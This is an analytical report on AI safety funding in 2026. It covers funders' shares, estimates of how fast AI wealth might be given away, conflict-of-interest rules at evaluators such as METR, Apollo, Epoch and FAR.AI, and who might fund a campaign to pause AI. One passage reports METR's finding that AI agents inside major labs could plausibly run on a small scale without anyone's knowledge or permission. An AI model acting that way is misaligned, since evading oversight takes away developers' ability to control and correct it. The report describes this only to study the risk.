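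Dustin Moskovitz also gives through more than one channel. He supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If he and Cari Tuna fund all of Coefficient Giving's grants, they will supply about 56% of the year's total, slightly more than the share Coefficient Giving controls.

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion allocation covers all catastrophic risks, so AI safety's share could be closer to $800 million if biosecurity grants continue at this year's pace. But Coefficient Giving expects its AI commitments alone to pass $1 billion, and if they do, the entry is about right.

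Manifund is one of the 13 funders and depends on donations, so it has some interest in describing the field as growing. *Regranting in 2026* promotes Manifund's grants with success stories, such as $2,500 for Neuronpedia, a previously unfunded project for studying the insides of AI models. But Manifund's own row is too small to affect the shares, and Manifund's footnotes explain where most of the weak numbers come from.

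More seriously, the Bulletin's table leaves out government institutes and everything AI companies spend on their own safety staff and computing. If research takes a fifth of Anthropic's computing bill, safety research at that company alone would use over $200 million of computing a year, more than Longview hopes to give. People outside the companies can estimate philanthropy's share of the money available to outsiders, but not its share of all AI safety spending.

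### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

The next table recalculates Coefficient Giving's share using less optimistic figures for the OpenAI Foundation and adding the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's planned budget is about $88 million for 2025/26 and $80 million for 2026/27.

| Assumptions | 2026 total, $ million | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, 2026 |
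|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The Bulletin's figures | 1,852 | 72% | 54% | 13% |
| B. The OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million | 1,732 | 72% | 58% | 8% |
| C. As B, with the UK institute added | 1,812 | 63% | 55% | 7% |
| D. As C, with $200 million of Coefficient Giving's money going to biosecurity | 1,612 | 63% | 50% | 8% |
| E. As C, but Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis give half what they plan | 1,612 | 63% | 62% | 8% |

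Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in every row. Even in row D it gives $800 million, four times Longview's target. The OpenAI Foundation's second place is less certain, because at $130 million it would fall behind Longview if Longview met that target.

The evidence for a fall in Coefficient Giving's share is weaker than the Bulletin's figures suggest. The fall almost disappears in row E, which halves three funders' plans. Halving them is arbitrary, but Longview has withdrawn the page with its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that includes other causes. The final figures for 2026 could therefore show anything from a large fall to almost none.

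These figures show no shift towards governments. The UK institute's share drops from 13% in 2025 to 4% in row C, because its budget shrank slightly while private giving tripled. If a third of the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 arrived in the current financial year, the institute's share would still be only about 7%. The equivalent US office is too small to change this conclusion.

The size of philanthropy's share also depends on how the OpenAI Foundation is classified. If it counts as philanthropy, philanthropy's share of the combined total was 87% in 2025 and will be 96% in row C. If it counts as AI company money, because its wealth consists of OpenAI stock, philanthropy's share in 2026 is about 88%, still slightly higher than in 2025.

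### What AI wealth might add each year

The case for a coming shift depends on money that nobody has spent yet. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of assets at May valuations: about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. She then assumed that the donors would like to spend a tenth of it each year:

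($220 billion + $90 billion + $60 billion) × 10% = $37 billion

If the companies' valuations doubled and donors aimed for 15%, the figure would be around $100 billion. Ransohoff described these sums as intended spending, and they cover every cause.

The assets still add up to about what she thought. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $190 billion at the March share price, allowing for new investors. The pledges by Anthropic's founders are worth about $111 billion at the listing price, and the staff pledges and company match come to $66 billion. The total is about $367 billion, excluding Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist in May. TechCrunch's $156 billion estimate for Anthropic is also a total of assets, so it isn't directly comparable to a year's grants.

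The 10% spending rate is much harder to defend. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records a July debate between Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption", since these donors may well spend faster than earlier ones, but he stressed that the estimate depended on the value of two volatile companies. Reich pointed out that the wealthy gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year in two earlier waves of new wealth, despite very public efforts to move private fortunes into philanthropy. In Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, puts the usual rate for the ultra-wealthy at 1.2% of assets. *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026) is also wary, because of the record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires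 to give away most of their wealth.

At 1.2%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $440 million a year, less than half of what Coefficient Giving has allocated for 2026. At her 10% rate, the same share would come to $3.7 billion a year, twice the Bulletin's total for the whole field.

The historical rate is an imperfect guide because it covers all the wealth of rich people, most of whom never promised to give it away. Ransohoff counted only assets already set aside or pledged. But the largest of her three pools, the OpenAI Foundation's stake, is so far being paid out at a lower rate than the ultra-wealthy usually give. The foundation has promised $1 billion over a year, which is about 0.5% of its stake, while 10% would be about $19 billion.

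### How slowly charitable accounts can pay

The 5% payout rule for private foundations does not apply to donor-advised funds, which will hold much of the Anthropic staff's giving, or to the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has said that fund will report on its activities, but Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, notes in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that such transparency is voluntary.

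In practice, donor-advised funds pay out faster than foundations, averaging around 15% to 20% a year according to Reich and 20% to 25% according to Ransohoff. Berger sees them as a modest problem for that reason, while Reich is much more critical. The industry does not publish figures for individual accounts, and an average can hide accounts that pay out nothing. If one donor pays out $400,000 from a $1 million account and another pays out nothing from an account of the same size, the average is 20% even though the second donor gave charities no money.

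The companies that run donor-advised funds earn fees on the money in them, so they gain when donors wait to give it away. Reich expects young, busy donors to be especially tempted to leave their money in these funds while they learn about philanthropy, and suggests they commit to paying out 10% or 20% a year. *To give now or to give later?* (The Boston Globe, 2024) reports a Boston College study's estimate that between 2014 and 2019 donors put $300 billion into donor-advised funds and private foundations that they would normally have given straight to charities.

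Anthropic's employees may behave differently. Reich himself argued that people who expect AI to bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to give now, because fewer causes may need money later. If the employees give now for that reason, Ransohoff's estimate could be too low.

### Staff and organisations

Funders need staff to decide where the money goes. The Bulletin counts about 140 full-time staff, including people in operations, working on AI safety at the 13 funders it covers. That is one for every $13 million the funders expect to give in 2026. At that ratio, giving an extra $3.7 billion a year would take about 280 more people, twice as many as the funders have now. Fewer would be needed if grants were larger, since a $160 million grant does not take 160 times as much work as a $1 million one. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes its grants with about one employee.

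Donors often resist hiring. In Reich's experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend their fortunes within their lifetimes and avoid a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. The Gates Foundation was meant to stay small but now employs well over a thousand people. Reich advises donors who want to keep their staff small to use an organisation such as Coefficient Giving, which also provides some of Asterisk's funding. Berger expects new donors to defer to Coefficient Giving on well under half of the money. That deference could increase its influence over grants even as Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the money shrinks.

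Using part-time evaluators is another way to deal with the shortage. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators by adding a fee of up to 2% to each grant. On a first round of about $45 million, that is at most $900,000, or $60,000 for each of the 15 evaluators it had confirmed by November. It originally planned a round of $15 million to $25 million, so this system can expand quickly. However, by 1 November Lightcone Commons had not published any results by which to judge its choices.

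There is less agreement about whether enough organisations exist to use the money. Ransohoff calculated that $50 billion a year could pay for 100 charities the size of GiveWell or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and concluded that far too few suitable groups exist. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) disputes this on the grounds that America's 1.8 million nonprofits already use about $600 billion a year. Ransohoff accepts that a sector of that size could absorb another $50 billion, but doubts whether it offers enough projects that these particular donors want to fund.

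The Fortune argument works better for food banks than for AI safety, where a new group needs researchers whom AI companies are also trying to hire. Some groups have still grown fast. BlueDot went from 6 staff to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. But Coefficient Giving received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted done in 2025, so it now looks for founders itself.

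There isn't enough money for all the small projects that apply. The founders of a new platform complain in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that big funders take months to decide and cannot handle grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The platform's first round, which closed in July 2026, had $1 million for 581 applicants. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the platform funded only 33, at an average of about $30,000 each. If all the winners were among those 91, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost less than $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what the Bulletin's funders expect to give this year.

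## Whether safety groups can take money from the companies they check

Some of the groups that Anthropic's staff are most likely to support also test or report on Anthropic. The same conflict of interest arises with other AI companies, because they, their employees and their shareholders give money to groups that are supposed to judge them independently. A few of these groups refuse all such money. Others accept it within limits, and several have published no rule on gifts from employees.

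### How the money could influence the work

Money from the AI industry can reach a safety group in four ways. A company can pay the group directly, through a grant or a fee for testing. An employee can donate their own money. The group can own shares in an AI company, which it bought or received from a donor. Or a pooled fund or other intermediary can pass on contributions from companies or their staff.

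A company that pays a safety group directly has the most influence over it, because the company chooses which tests to commission and whether to pay again. Suppose a group with a budget of $10 million gets $4 million from one AI company and then finds a serious flaw in that company's new model. Publishing the finding could put that $4 million at risk, even if the company never makes a threat.

Employees' gifts usually come without a contract, and the donors may want the group to be tough on their employer. But a group that hopes for more gifts from the company's employees has reason to study what they consider important and to hire people they respect. This bias would be hard for outsiders to spot because it would affect which questions the group asked. For example, the group might do excellent work on monitoring AI agents but never ask whether the company should stop building them.

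Owning shares creates a more direct financial interest. If a group held $5 million of a company's stock and published a critical report that lowered the price by 4%, the group would lose $200,000. Selling the shares would end that interest.

Donors who give through an intermediary, such as a pooled fund, have less influence because they often don't choose the recipient. But a safety group may not know how much of the fund's money came from employees of a company it tests, and the group's readers are even less likely to know.

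### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that refuses company money still needs access to company models. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, has never accepted funding from AI companies. But it depends on them for unreleased models and unpublished information, and it heavily uses free credits for their systems.

METR described the effects of that dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they lacked the means to make such an operation highly robust.

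METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies, though it stands by its conclusions.

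The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. But a company could withdraw without disclosure, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. A ban on donations would not have prevented either the approval requirement or the undisclosed withdrawal option.

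### What the groups' own rules allow

METR's rule on donations from AI company employees has become stricter. In an earlier appeal for funds, Beth Barnes of METR wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter than that. According to its donation page, *Why donate?*, METR now refuses any gift "made by or at the direction of" an employee of a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models.

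The words "at the direction of" matter because many employees will give through donor-advised funds. The fund's sponsor is legally the donor, so a rule about employees' own gifts could miss these donations. Pooled funds are harder to cover, because an employee who gives to one and lets its manager choose the grantees has not directed money to any of them. METR takes money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, and Transformer expects Longview to receive gifts from Anthropic staff.

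Two other organisations refuse money from companies and from their employees: the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, and the Astralis Foundation, which helps to fund METR. Transformer named Astralis among the likely recipients of Anthropic employees' donations, but the rule described in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* would bar current employees from giving to it.

Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but has accepted gifts from ordinary employees at all of the frontier companies, according to its *Donate*. It describes these donors as people who strongly want their own industry regulated. Executives have more power over a company's decisions, but rank is a poor guide to financial interest, since an early engineer with no management role may own far more stock than an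 executive who joined last year.

Apollo Research thinks companies should pay to have their models tested. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it charges clients a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also refuses grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the client. Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, had a similar financial interest and sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work.

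Apollo published its norms in November 2025. The next month, the Frontier Model Forum named it as a recipient of a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The grant may well comply with Apollo's rule, because it came from a pooled fund with other donors and not from a client. But some of the money came from companies whose models an evaluator like Apollo needs to test.

Epoch AI also works for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic since 2024. Epoch developed FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, with OpenAI, and in 2026 used it to evaluate a system from Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor.

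Before taking on such work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence and whether the results will be public, though it allows exceptions to its priority on publication. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors do not subsidise companies. It also promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement on access to data.

Epoch AI is also the clearest example of a group that owns shares. Its diversified portfolio includes AI and semiconductor companies, and it reasons that any gains would come when its work mattered most. This makes sense as a hedge, because rapid AI progress would probably raise both the share prices and the demand for Epoch's data. But investors may read that data too, so Epoch has a small financial interest in how they react to it. Diversification reduces its financial interest in any one company more than its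 interest in the industry.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, allows no more than 10% of its annual revenue to come from for-profit AI developers or charities acting on their behalf, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. The policy does not cover personal gifts from those developers' employees. In March, Transformer found that FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published conflict-of-interest policy on such gifts. A group without a rule will have to make one when somebody offers it a large sum, and refusing is hardest then.

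| Group | Money from AI companies | Personal gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free credits | Refuses them |
| Tarbell | Refuses it | Refuses them for now |
| Astralis | Refuses it | Refuses them |
| Encode | Refuses it | Accepts them, except from executives |
| Apollo Research | Accepts fees, but no other grants from organisations it tests | No published rule |
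| FAR.AI | Accepts up to 10% of revenue | No published rule |
| Epoch AI | Accepts paid work | No published rule |

### FAR.AI's mixed funding

FAR.AI's funding shows how hard it is to separate AI company money from other money. It secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff to more than 30 and to start a team whose work would include developing ways to verify AI developers' safety claims.

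These five funders are less independent of one another, and of AI companies, than they look. Coefficient Giving's main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is reportedly one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. A former chief executive of Google funds Schmidt Sciences. The AI Safety Fund takes money from four AI companies, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has received grants from Coefficient Giving.

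None of this breaches FAR.AI's limit. If the whole $30 million counted as one year's revenue, the limit would be $3 million, while grants in the AI Safety Fund's latest round averaged about $450,000. The clause on charities may soon matter more, because the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, plans to support independent evaluators. FAR.AI would have to decide whether a foundation that controls a developer is also acting on the developer's behalf.

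FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish what it learns from paid work, apart from confidential information, and has turned down contracts that would restrict this. Its rules allow it to hold back a finding to prevent clear harm, for example until a company has fixed a security flaw, but not to protect the company from competitors. Even so, confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models, which are the tests that regulators and the public might most want to see.

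### Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers

Anthropic's current safety policy, announced in February 2026, recommends that leading AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims. It requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, then pointed out a difficulty on the web forum LessWrong, writing that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers, as Transformer reported.

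Whether such donations create a financial interest depends on how Anthropic interprets its own rule. A charity that owned Anthropic shares would clearly have a financial interest. If a charity owned no shares but got half its income from Anthropic employees, a fall in the share price could still cut its donations the following year.

Anthropic's equity match complicates rules like Encode's, which bars corporate money but allows employees' donations. At the 3-to-1 rate for early employees, $3 million of a $4 million gift would come from Anthropic itself. A safety group with such a rule would need to decide whether the matched part counts as corporate money.

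METR avoids the problem by refusing employees' gifts. If Anthropic applied its rule strictly, a reviewer that depended on such gifts would have to give up either the gifts or the review work. Under a looser application it could keep both, but readers would have good reason to doubt its independence.

### Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic

The older philanthropy had a similar conflict. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. His wife, Cari Tuna, told Forbes India that it was not yet obvious then that AI laboratories would make money. Early in 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave $30 million to its nonprofit in 2017.

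For about four years, the couple who paid for much of the field personally owned part of a company that some of their grantees studied. Forbes valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since February 2026 alone, so the shares could now be worth some $2 billion if the nonprofit has kept them all.

Moving the shares stopped the couple from profiting personally, but a higher Anthropic share price could still mean more money for causes they support. According to KSL, a spokesperson told The New York Times that the stake had gone to a nonprofit that the couple have not named. Without the name, outsiders cannot check who controls the shares, whether the nonprofit has sold any, or whether groups that assess Anthropic benefit from them.

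Coefficient Giving has a clearer policy for its own investments. It announced on 22 October 2026 that by default it would immediately give any shares it received from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

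Since the malaria charity does not assess AI companies, its financial interest in their success does not harm AI safety research. But Coefficient Giving could benefit indirectly, because it is also a large malaria funder. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would provide another $2 billion for malaria grants in 2027 and 2028. If the charity sold its shares for $200 million, Coefficient Giving could move $200 million of its own malaria funding to something else. That prospect is remote, since the shares will not produce cash for some time and Coefficient Giving has already committed its malaria money through 2028.

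The policy applies to future investments, so it does not seem to cover the couple's older Anthropic stake. It also leaves Coefficient Giving with a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff, even if it owns no shares in the company, because it is looking for wealthy donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two expected main channels for the new AI wealth.

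Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of denying her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Karnofsky's ties to both Coefficient Giving and Anthropic make the charge more plausible, since a halt would hurt Anthropic badly. But a funder would have made the same decision if it thought public campaigns for a halt would fail or damage its own reputation.

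There is also evidence against Elmore's accusation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", referring to AI companies. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the accusation. It could still have a subtler preference for groups that Anthropic likes. Testing for that would require comparing its decisions on equally strong applicants who disagreed about slowing AI down, but its rejections are mostly private.

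### The case for taking the money

Refusing AI money can make an evaluator worse at its job. Barnes wrote that METR needs to recruit people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that its ability to do so depends partly on fundraising because those companies pay so much. Employees of those companies are also among the donors who best understand the work.

Refusing company money could also make a group more dependent on Coefficient Giving. METR has avoided this. Its listed main supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. But METR is unusually well known, and a new group with one promising test would struggle to attract such a range of funders.

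Apollo defends fees by arguing that evaluators should work like their counterparts in established industries. Companies pay for their own financial audits, for instance. If charities test AI models for free, donors cover a business cost for some of the most valuable companies in the world, and FAR.AI and Epoch charge companies partly to avoid this. But the comparison has a weakness, since a company can usually replace an auditor it dislikes. Apollo refuses payments that depend on results, which protects a single evaluation, but the client can still hire someone more agreeable for the next one.

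Encode's experience suggests that some employees give because they want their own companies to face stricter rules. An evaluator funded by such people might even be harder on the industry than one funded by outsiders. But Leif Wenar, the Stanford philosopher, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. A forum user quoted in the same article warned that critics could easily portray groups that accept the money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Because an evaluation is useful only if people believe it, that would seriously harm the groups even if the money didn't affect their work.

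Spreading donations across channels will not fully answer that criticism because, as The Next Web points out, founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate grants all come from the same few companies. But an AI company that can cancel a contract after one bad result cannot easily stop hundreds of employees from giving to whomever they like.

### Pools, levies, disclosure and small donors

One remedy is a blind pool, in which donors would pay into a fund and an independent panel would choose the recipients. No donor could attach conditions to a grant or learn which group had received their money. Existing pools have only some of these features. According to Zvi, donors to Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, can choose whose evaluations to follow or fund organisations directly. The AI Safety Fund combines money from several companies, but those companies' own industry body manages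 it.

A fully blind pool would conflict with disclosure, because a group that did not know its donors could not tell readers about them. The pool could avoid this by publishing a list of all its donors and the amounts they gave, without linking any of them to a grant. But contributions would still be voluntary, so Anthropic's employees could stop giving if the panel kept funding Anthropic's critics.

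A compulsory levy would solve that problem. Governments could charge each large AI developer a small share of its revenue and have an independent body spend the money on testing. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a levy of 0.1% would have raised:

$16.3 billion × 0.1% = $16.3 million

That sum, from one company in six months, is more than the AI Safety Fund started with. Under a levy, no company could withdraw its money after a bad result. But a levy needs legislation, and a government that wanted to promote its AI industry might appoint an undemanding body to spend the proceeds. The total would also rise with the industry's revenue, so evaluators as a group would still gain from its growth. METR's experience suggests that money is not enough. The law would also have to give evaluators access to models and the right to publish, or they would still need the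 companies' goodwill.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to start with. Epoch publishes the names of donors who give $70,000 or more, and FAR.AI promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for AI developers. In its article on Anthropic's donors, Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving funds it and that two other people or organisations discussed in the article had given to its publisher. Transformer added one of these disclosures after publication, so even a careful outlet can miss a connection.

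A list of donors shows that a conflict of interest exists, but not whether it affected the work. METR's description of what it left out of its risk report, and why, is more useful for judging that. Common standards would also let readers compare evaluators. METR's staff contributed to one called AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

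Some organisations limit a donor's influence without refusing the donation. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found, accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, so that companies cannot pay for particular programmes, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The companies can still stop giving altogether, but a cap on a donor's share of the budget limits how much a group would lose. GiveWell (2017) limits support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses. With the same cap, a group with a $10 million budget would lose at most $2 million if its largest donor left. Under METR's former limit on employees' gifts, the same group could have lost almost $5 million.

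Having many small donors also protects a group from depending on any one of them, as long as they do not all work for the same company. If 100 Anthropic employees each gave $50,000 to a group with a $10 million budget, each would provide only 0.5% of its income, but half the budget would depend on one company's share price and on how its staff felt about the group's latest report. A cap on funding from any one donor would work better if it treated all employees of one company as a single donor and counted any shares the company gave to match their donations as company money.

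## What each kind of funder pays for and what it leaves out

A funder can influence AI safety research by choosing which subjects to pay for, even if it never asks anyone to change a finding. Foundations, governments and AI companies all pay outsiders to test models, study alignment and guard against misuse. Only foundations have a public record of backing groups that want to slow or stop AI development. Few funders of any kind show an interest in AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could suffer and how people should treat them if so.

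### The funders compared

In the table below, "grants" means that at least one funder in the row has announced, recommended or paid money for such work outside its own organisation. "Interest" means a stated aim or in-house work, but no traceable outside grant.

| Funder | Model testing | Alignment theory | Interpretability | Security and misuse | Policy advocacy | Limits on AI development | Welfare of AI systems |
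|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Grants | Grants | Grants | Grants | Grants | Grants | Interest |
| Governments | Grants | Grants | Grants | Grants | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| AI companies | Grants | Grants | Grants | Grants | Grants | No evidence | Interest |
| OpenAI Foundation | Interest | Interest | No evidence | Interest | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
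| Anthropic donors | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Grants | No evidence | No evidence |

A cell marked "grants" may represent very little money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million to AI work in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). It recommended $1.6 million of that, about 5%, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of more powerful AI. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution for alignment research was a hundred times as large.

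The OpenAI Foundation's row starts with the October 2025 restructuring, so it leaves out the nonprofit's 2024 grants to Berkeley and the AI Safety Fund. The row for Anthropic's donors has only one entry, based on employees' gifts to the campaign group Encode, because little of their giving is public.

### Incentives, law, expertise and habit

Self-interest explains the column on limits better than it explains the others. An AI company that funded a campaign to slow AI would be paying to shrink its own business, and the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors hold shares that could lose value. A financial stake makes some grants less likely but doesn't rule them out. Jaan Tallinn is reportedly one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, yet he supports limits on AI. He is also putting at least $5 million towards a prize for starting independently supervised security inspections between rival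 AI companies, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

Law and programme rules explain other gaps. The AI Security Institute limits the Alignment Project to work on reducing the risks from misaligned AI systems, so it doesn't fund campaigning. Ministers who want limits on AI can propose a law themselves, so they have little reason to fund lobbying for one. Tax law bars foundations from taking part in election campaigns, but a company can give to a group like Public First Action.

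Expertise matters more for technical work. Governments have staff with security clearances, so they test whether models could help build weapons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that universities are well suited to interpretability research because it does not require the largest models and produces publishable papers.

Habit and high costs hold back research on how people use AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a purely computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of people interacting with AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It cites OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project as programmes that mainly funded technical work. An average Alignment Project grant, about £450,000, would cover only a few studies with human participants.

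None of these explanations accounts well for why funders neglect AI welfare. If AI systems turned out to matter morally, Anthropic might have to change how it trains and sells its models, yet it published work on the subject in 2025. Most foundations would not have to make such changes, but they have shown less interest. Macroscopic names AI welfare as one of its priorities, while Longview's private fund for "digital minds" no longer has a working web page. Perhaps grantmakers avoid the subject because there is so little agreed science for judging proposals.

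### Who would pay for a campaign to halt AI development

The international campaign group PauseAI has published a plan for how it would spend more than €1.2 million. It would hire press and policy directors, give more money to its national chapters, and pay a public relations agency to run an international media campaign with a petition. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group has raised about $600,000 since it started in 2023. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action total more than 60 times that $600,000.

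Governments and companies are the least likely to pay for the campaign. It would not qualify for funding from the Alignment Project or from AI Forge, which offers US universities awards of about $1.5 million for technical research. An AI company could legally support it, but none has announced a gift of this kind. The OpenAI Foundation would put the value of its OpenAI shares at risk by supporting the campaign.

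Anthropic's employees are a stranger case. PauseAI US, a separate American group, is a 501(c)(3) charity, the type of recipient that Anthropic's equity match covers. If an early employee gave it $25,000 of shares at the 3-to-1 rate, Anthropic would add $75,000:

$75,000 ÷ ($25,000 + $75,000) = 75%

The company would then be the main donor to a group that wants to stop it from building more powerful models. The terms of the match reported so far would allow this, but the full rules may not. There is no public sign that any employee has tried it.

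Coefficient Giving could afford the campaign many times over. US tax law penalises a private foundation like Good Ventures for earmarking a grant for lobbying, but allows it to give a charity general support. Coefficient Giving's own judgement is therefore more likely to be the obstacle than the law. It turned PauseAI US down, according to Holly Elmore, but it has paid for work that could help enforce a limit, whether or not that was the work's purpose. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres.

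Tallinn is the most promising large donor because he is interested in restricting AI, but his fund's rule against work likely to inflame public debate could be a problem for any protest movement. PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, faced questions after an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026 (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). A campaign would probably have to show the fund how it keeps its supporters peaceful and its message measured.

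Lightcone Commons and the Future of Life Institute are also plausible sources, though smaller ones. The 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI and would presumably be sympathetic. The Future of Life Institute pays people who make videos and other media about AI risk, and in September 2026 it gave priority to subjects such as loss of control, but it would not fund an entire campaign that way.

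Small donors fund some political groups, which many common sources of charitable funding exclude, according to PauseAI US's founder. She recalls in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 let her leave her previous job. Budgets that rely on small gifts are fragile, and PauseAI's British branch had money only until the end of June 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

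### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on how sponsors affect research comes from trials of drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

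Cochrane reported its results as risk ratios, where 1 means that sponsored and independent studies were equally likely to favour the product.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
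| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

If half of all independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did:

50% × 1.27 = 63.5%

The interval for harms includes 1, so the four papers cannot settle whether sponsorship affects what studies report about side effects.

Sponsored studies were as sound as the others on most standard checks and better at blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who is getting the treatment), so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, suggested instead that companies compare their drug with an unsuitable alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Cochrane also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

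Some studies have found no significant effect, but they can be too small to count for much. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of additives to infant formula. Of the 40 trials with industry sponsors, 32 reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 known to be independent:

(32 ÷ 40) ÷ (7 ÷ 11) = 1.26

That is close to Cochrane's ratios, and with only 11 independent trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

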